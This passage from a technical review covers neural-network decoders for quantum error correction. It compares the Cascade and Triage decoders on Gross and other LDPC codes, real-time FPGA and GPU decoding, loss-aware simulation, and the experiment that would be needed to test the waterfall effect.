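The main obstacle was producing training data. Fast simulators such as Stim can assume that each fault always triggers the same checks and that the effects of several faults add up. Neither assumption holds for qubit loss, so the team wrote a simulator that switches off the gates of lost qubits separately in each shot. It is about 1,000 times faster than earlier methods for simulating loss.

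On surface codes of distance 5 to 11, the network was about as accurate as a slow search for the most likely error. For the Gross code, the team trained a network with 24 blocks of width 512 on about 1.5 billion examples. At p = 1%, the logical error rate was 2,000 times lower when all errors were detected losses than when all were ordinary errors. At p = 0.7%, with losses making up 98% of errors, the network made about 1,000 times fewer logical errors than a version of Relay adapted for loss. The team could not determine how close the network came to the best possible accuracy, because the slow search often failed to finish a shot within 15 minutes.

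The results also support the waterfall effect. On the Gross code, the exponent of the error curve peaked at high noise and fell at lower noise. When most errors were losses, the exponent exceeded 12 over part of the range, even though 12 or fewer losses can cause a failure. This evidence comes from a different research group and a newly trained network, though the network is closely based on Cascade.

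Staples and colleagues assume that the machine detects atom loss perfectly. A real detector would sometimes miss a lost atom or report an atom as lost when it is still there, and the network would have to learn from simulations that include those mistakes.

### Errors that strike many qubits at once

The April simulations contain no event that affects more than the two qubits in a gate. In long tests of simpler codes on its superconducting chips, Google Quantum AI found bursts of errors about once an hour, or once in three billion rounds.

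If every burst caused a failure, bursts at Google's rate would raise Cascade's failure rate for a Gross-code block at p = 0.1% by about a quarter. They would matter far more on better hardware, because halving p makes ordinary failures roughly 100 times rarer but may not make bursts any rarer.

A burst that scrambles most of a code block leaves too little information for any decoder, so retraining could help only with smaller bursts. If bursts came once an hour, a machine would record only 168 in a week, so a network would have to learn mostly from simulated ones. Preventing bursts in the hardware seems more promising.

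On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues found that checks were correlated only within a round and between neighbouring rounds, which rules out frequent, long-lasting disturbances. But the experiment covered only about 1.3 million rounds, too few to reveal events as rare as Google's.

### Logical gates

A useful computer also has to operate on its logical qubits. A CNOT gate between two code blocks copies bit flips from the first block to the second and phase flips from the second to the first. After the gate, a decoder needs the syndromes of both blocks to decode either one, but Cascade receives only one.

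Stim can simulate Clifford gates, so training data for them are easy to generate. The Gross code poses an additional problem because logical measurements connect extra qubits to the block, which breaks the regular pattern that lets Cascade use the same weights everywhere. *Certified decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2026) warns that the Gross code's roughly tenfold reduction in qubits applies to memory and is less clear once logical operations are included.

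The four researchers behind Cascade had already worked on this problem with a different decoder in *Neural decoders for universal quantum algorithms* (PRX Intelligence, 2026). Staples and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that neural decoders can match a search for the most likely error, but note that its tests with detected losses used small codes at fairly high logical error rates. The paper therefore doesn't show how Cascade would perform during operations on the Gross code.

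Experiments on Helios have tested gates on hardware, but not neural decoders. Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford gates, with a round of checks after every seven gates. The error per gate was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ on unprotected qubits, 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5. The team decoded these runs afterwards with Tesseract.

### Decoding while the machine runs

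In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a neural decoder in real time alongside a superconducting chip with a distance-3 surface code, which uses 17 qubits. Their decoder is a small recurrent network with 32 memory units and 6-bit weights. The team trained it on simulated data and then fine-tuned it on experimental data.

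The network itself takes 124 nanoseconds. From the end of the readout pulse to the start of a correction pulse, the whole loop takes 550 nanoseconds:

- 222 ns to finish collecting the readout signal
- 148 ns to calculate the syndrome, run the network and record the result
- 180 ns for the remaining electronics

A round lasts 1.25 microseconds, so the correction arrives well before the next round ends. Accuracy fell when the team applied corrections less than 550 nanoseconds after the measurement, because the decoder's answer had not yet reached the control electronics.

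The logical error rate was 6.9% per round with the network decoding live and 7.2% with ordinary matching run afterwards, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points. The experiment tests speed more than accuracy. At 7% per round, the logical signal falls to about a quarter of its initial strength within ten rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the network makes the rare mistakes that matter on good hardware.

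Yang and colleagues also applied corrections in the middle of a circuit with a non-Clifford rotation. Such gates need live decoding because they change earlier errors. A T gate, for example, turns a bit flip into a combination of a bit flip and a Y error. When the team injected errors, correcting them live preserved much more of the logical signal than leaving them uncorrected. The rotation itself was not protected against faults, and the team discarded shots in which certain check results changed sign between rounds.

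A larger code would need a larger network. Yang and colleagues estimate that today's best FPGAs could run their design up to about distance 13. Rapids, a different design, reaches distance 19 in chip layouts but has not run beside a quantum processor.

Neutral-atom machines have more time per round, but they take longer to read out their qubits. In *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) connected a camera system to a graphics processor and tested the decoding with simulated syndromes. For a distance-7 surface code with a neural decoder, the decoder's output was ready 0.76 milliseconds after the camera exposure ended. Reading and processing the image took about 0.4 milliseconds, leaving roughly 0.36 milliseconds for decoding. The system does not yet send corrections to the atoms.

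Cascade takes about half a millisecond to decode a 12-round Gross-code shot, so the total delay with a similar camera system would be close to a millisecond. It could be longer, because the Gross code has 144 check qubits to photograph, compared with 48 for the distance-7 surface code.

### Codes with hundreds of logical qubits

Cascade's largest tested block has 12 logical qubits. *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Triage, a neural decoder for two much denser codes. One stores 148 logical qubits in 1,122 data qubits, and the other stores 580 in 1,152.

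Cascade predicts logical flips directly, whereas Triage predicts which physical faults occurred, which brings back the four-corner problem from belief propagation. Each of the four faults has a probability of about 50%, so deciding each one separately may select neither correct pair. Hu and colleagues proved that even exact probabilities don't solve this. For their two codes, under a noise model with independent bit and phase flips, the chance of getting an answer that doesn't fit the syndrome falls no faster than p⁴, however large the code distance.

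Triage handles these cases in stages. A network that passes learned messages between faults and checks proposes a set of faults. If some checks remain unexplained, it runs again on those, for up to four passes. For the few shots that are still unresolved, Triage assumes that one or more suspicious faults happened, decodes the altered syndrome and adds the assumed faults back to the answer. In the four-corner example, once fault 1 is assumed, the first pair needs one more fault and the alternative needs three, which breaks the tie.

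At p = 1.5%, Triage had a logical error rate of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per logical qubit per round on the 148-qubit code, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for BP+OSD. On the 580-qubit code, its rate was 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ for a decoder that combines belief propagation, Relay and an exact search. Triage's rate on the 148-qubit code is uncertain because it corresponds to only about three failures in 41 million shots, the most the team ran at any setting.

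Triage took 2.4 milliseconds per shot on the smaller code and 12.3 on the larger, running in batches of 64 on a graphics processor. The rival decoders took 815 and 349 milliseconds, but they ran on ordinary processors.

These tests used the simpler phenomenological noise model, so the 1.5% is not comparable with the 0.1% to 0.2% in Cascade's tests. Hu and colleagues name circuit-level noise, logical operations and experimental data as the next steps.

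### Drifting noise

Hu and colleagues also tested decoders with the wrong information about the noise. They kept the simulated noise fixed and randomly changed the fault probabilities they gave the decoder, typically by up to 50%. The failure rate of Triage's network barely changed, at 1.01 times the original on one code and 0.98 times on the other. The conventional decoders failed 1.6 to 2.1 times as often.

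This evidence is weaker than it seems because the team trained the network at a single noise level, and it may have learned to rely little on the probabilities it receives. Cascade receives no such probabilities. The test also doesn't cover Triage's final search stage or the harder question of how a trained network performs when the noise itself changes.

Yang and colleagues changed the noise on a real chip by adding extra errors to one data qubit before each round. As these errors increased, their network stayed about as accurate as a matching decoder. A change in noise that affects many qubits in different ways could be harder to handle.

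Retraining needs examples with known answers, which a computer doesn't produce during a calculation. But engineers could use the constant stream of syndromes to estimate the current fault rates, update a simulator and generate new training data. On Helios, unusually high trigger rates for some checks revealed a software bug in how the machine tracked its qubits' phases. The bug barely affected the logical error rate, which shows that syndromes can expose a change in the noise before it causes many failures.

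Retraining the largest bicycle-code network from scratch takes up to 100 hours, which is fast enough for changes over weeks but not over hours. Updating an existing network could keep up with the faster changes if it takes much less time.

### What a hardware test of the waterfall would need

Nobody appears to have run the Gross code on a quantum computer, so the waterfall has not been tested directly in an experiment. A smaller bicycle code would not be a good substitute, because IBM's fits show little change in slope even for the 72-qubit code.

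The emulator data from Helios may hint at the waterfall effect. With the Tesseract decoder, Λ rose from 11.5 between distances 3 and 5 to 16 between distances 5 and 7, whereas the standard formula predicts a constant value. Λ did not rise with Frontier, which would be expected if that decoder's lower accuracy hides the effect. However, very small codes can depart from the formula for other reasons, and the three failures on hardware at distance 7 are too few to confirm or rule out the effect.

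For the Gross code, the number of shots depends strongly on the physical error rate. The table uses the telescoping decoder's measured logical error rates at 0.1% and 0.2%, and extrapolates them to higher noise with the two exponents from the Cascade preprint. Each shot has 12 rounds, and the times exclude preparation and final readout.

| p | Logical error rate | Shots for 100 failures | Neutral atoms, 4.45 ms per round | Superconducting chip, 1.1 µs per round |
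|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 49,000 | 44 minutes | Under a second |
| 0.3% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 million | 15 hours | 13 seconds |
| 0.2% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 52 million | 32 days | 11 minutes |
| 0.1% | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 billion | 18 years | 38 hours |

The easiest test would compare physical error rates of 0.4% and 0.3%. Between them, logical errors should fall by a factor of about 6 under the standard formula and about 21 under the waterfall effect. With 100 failures at each rate, the measured factor would have an uncertainty of about 14%, so roughly a million shots would be enough to distinguish the two predictions. Seeing the curve flatten again would require data at 0.2% and 0.1%, which only a superconducting machine could collect in a reasonable time.

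The machine would need 288 qubits with the Gross code's long-range connections, and total noise equivalent to p = 0.3% or lower. The experimenters could then add errors deliberately to reach 0.4%. Helios's two-qubit gates, with an error rate of 0.084%, are already good enough, but gates cause less than half of that machine's noise. Lavasani and colleagues also used at most 78 qubits at once. Reusing check qubits within a round would reduce the number needed, but it would make rounds longer and cause more errors on waiting qubits. A memory experiment would not need live decoding.
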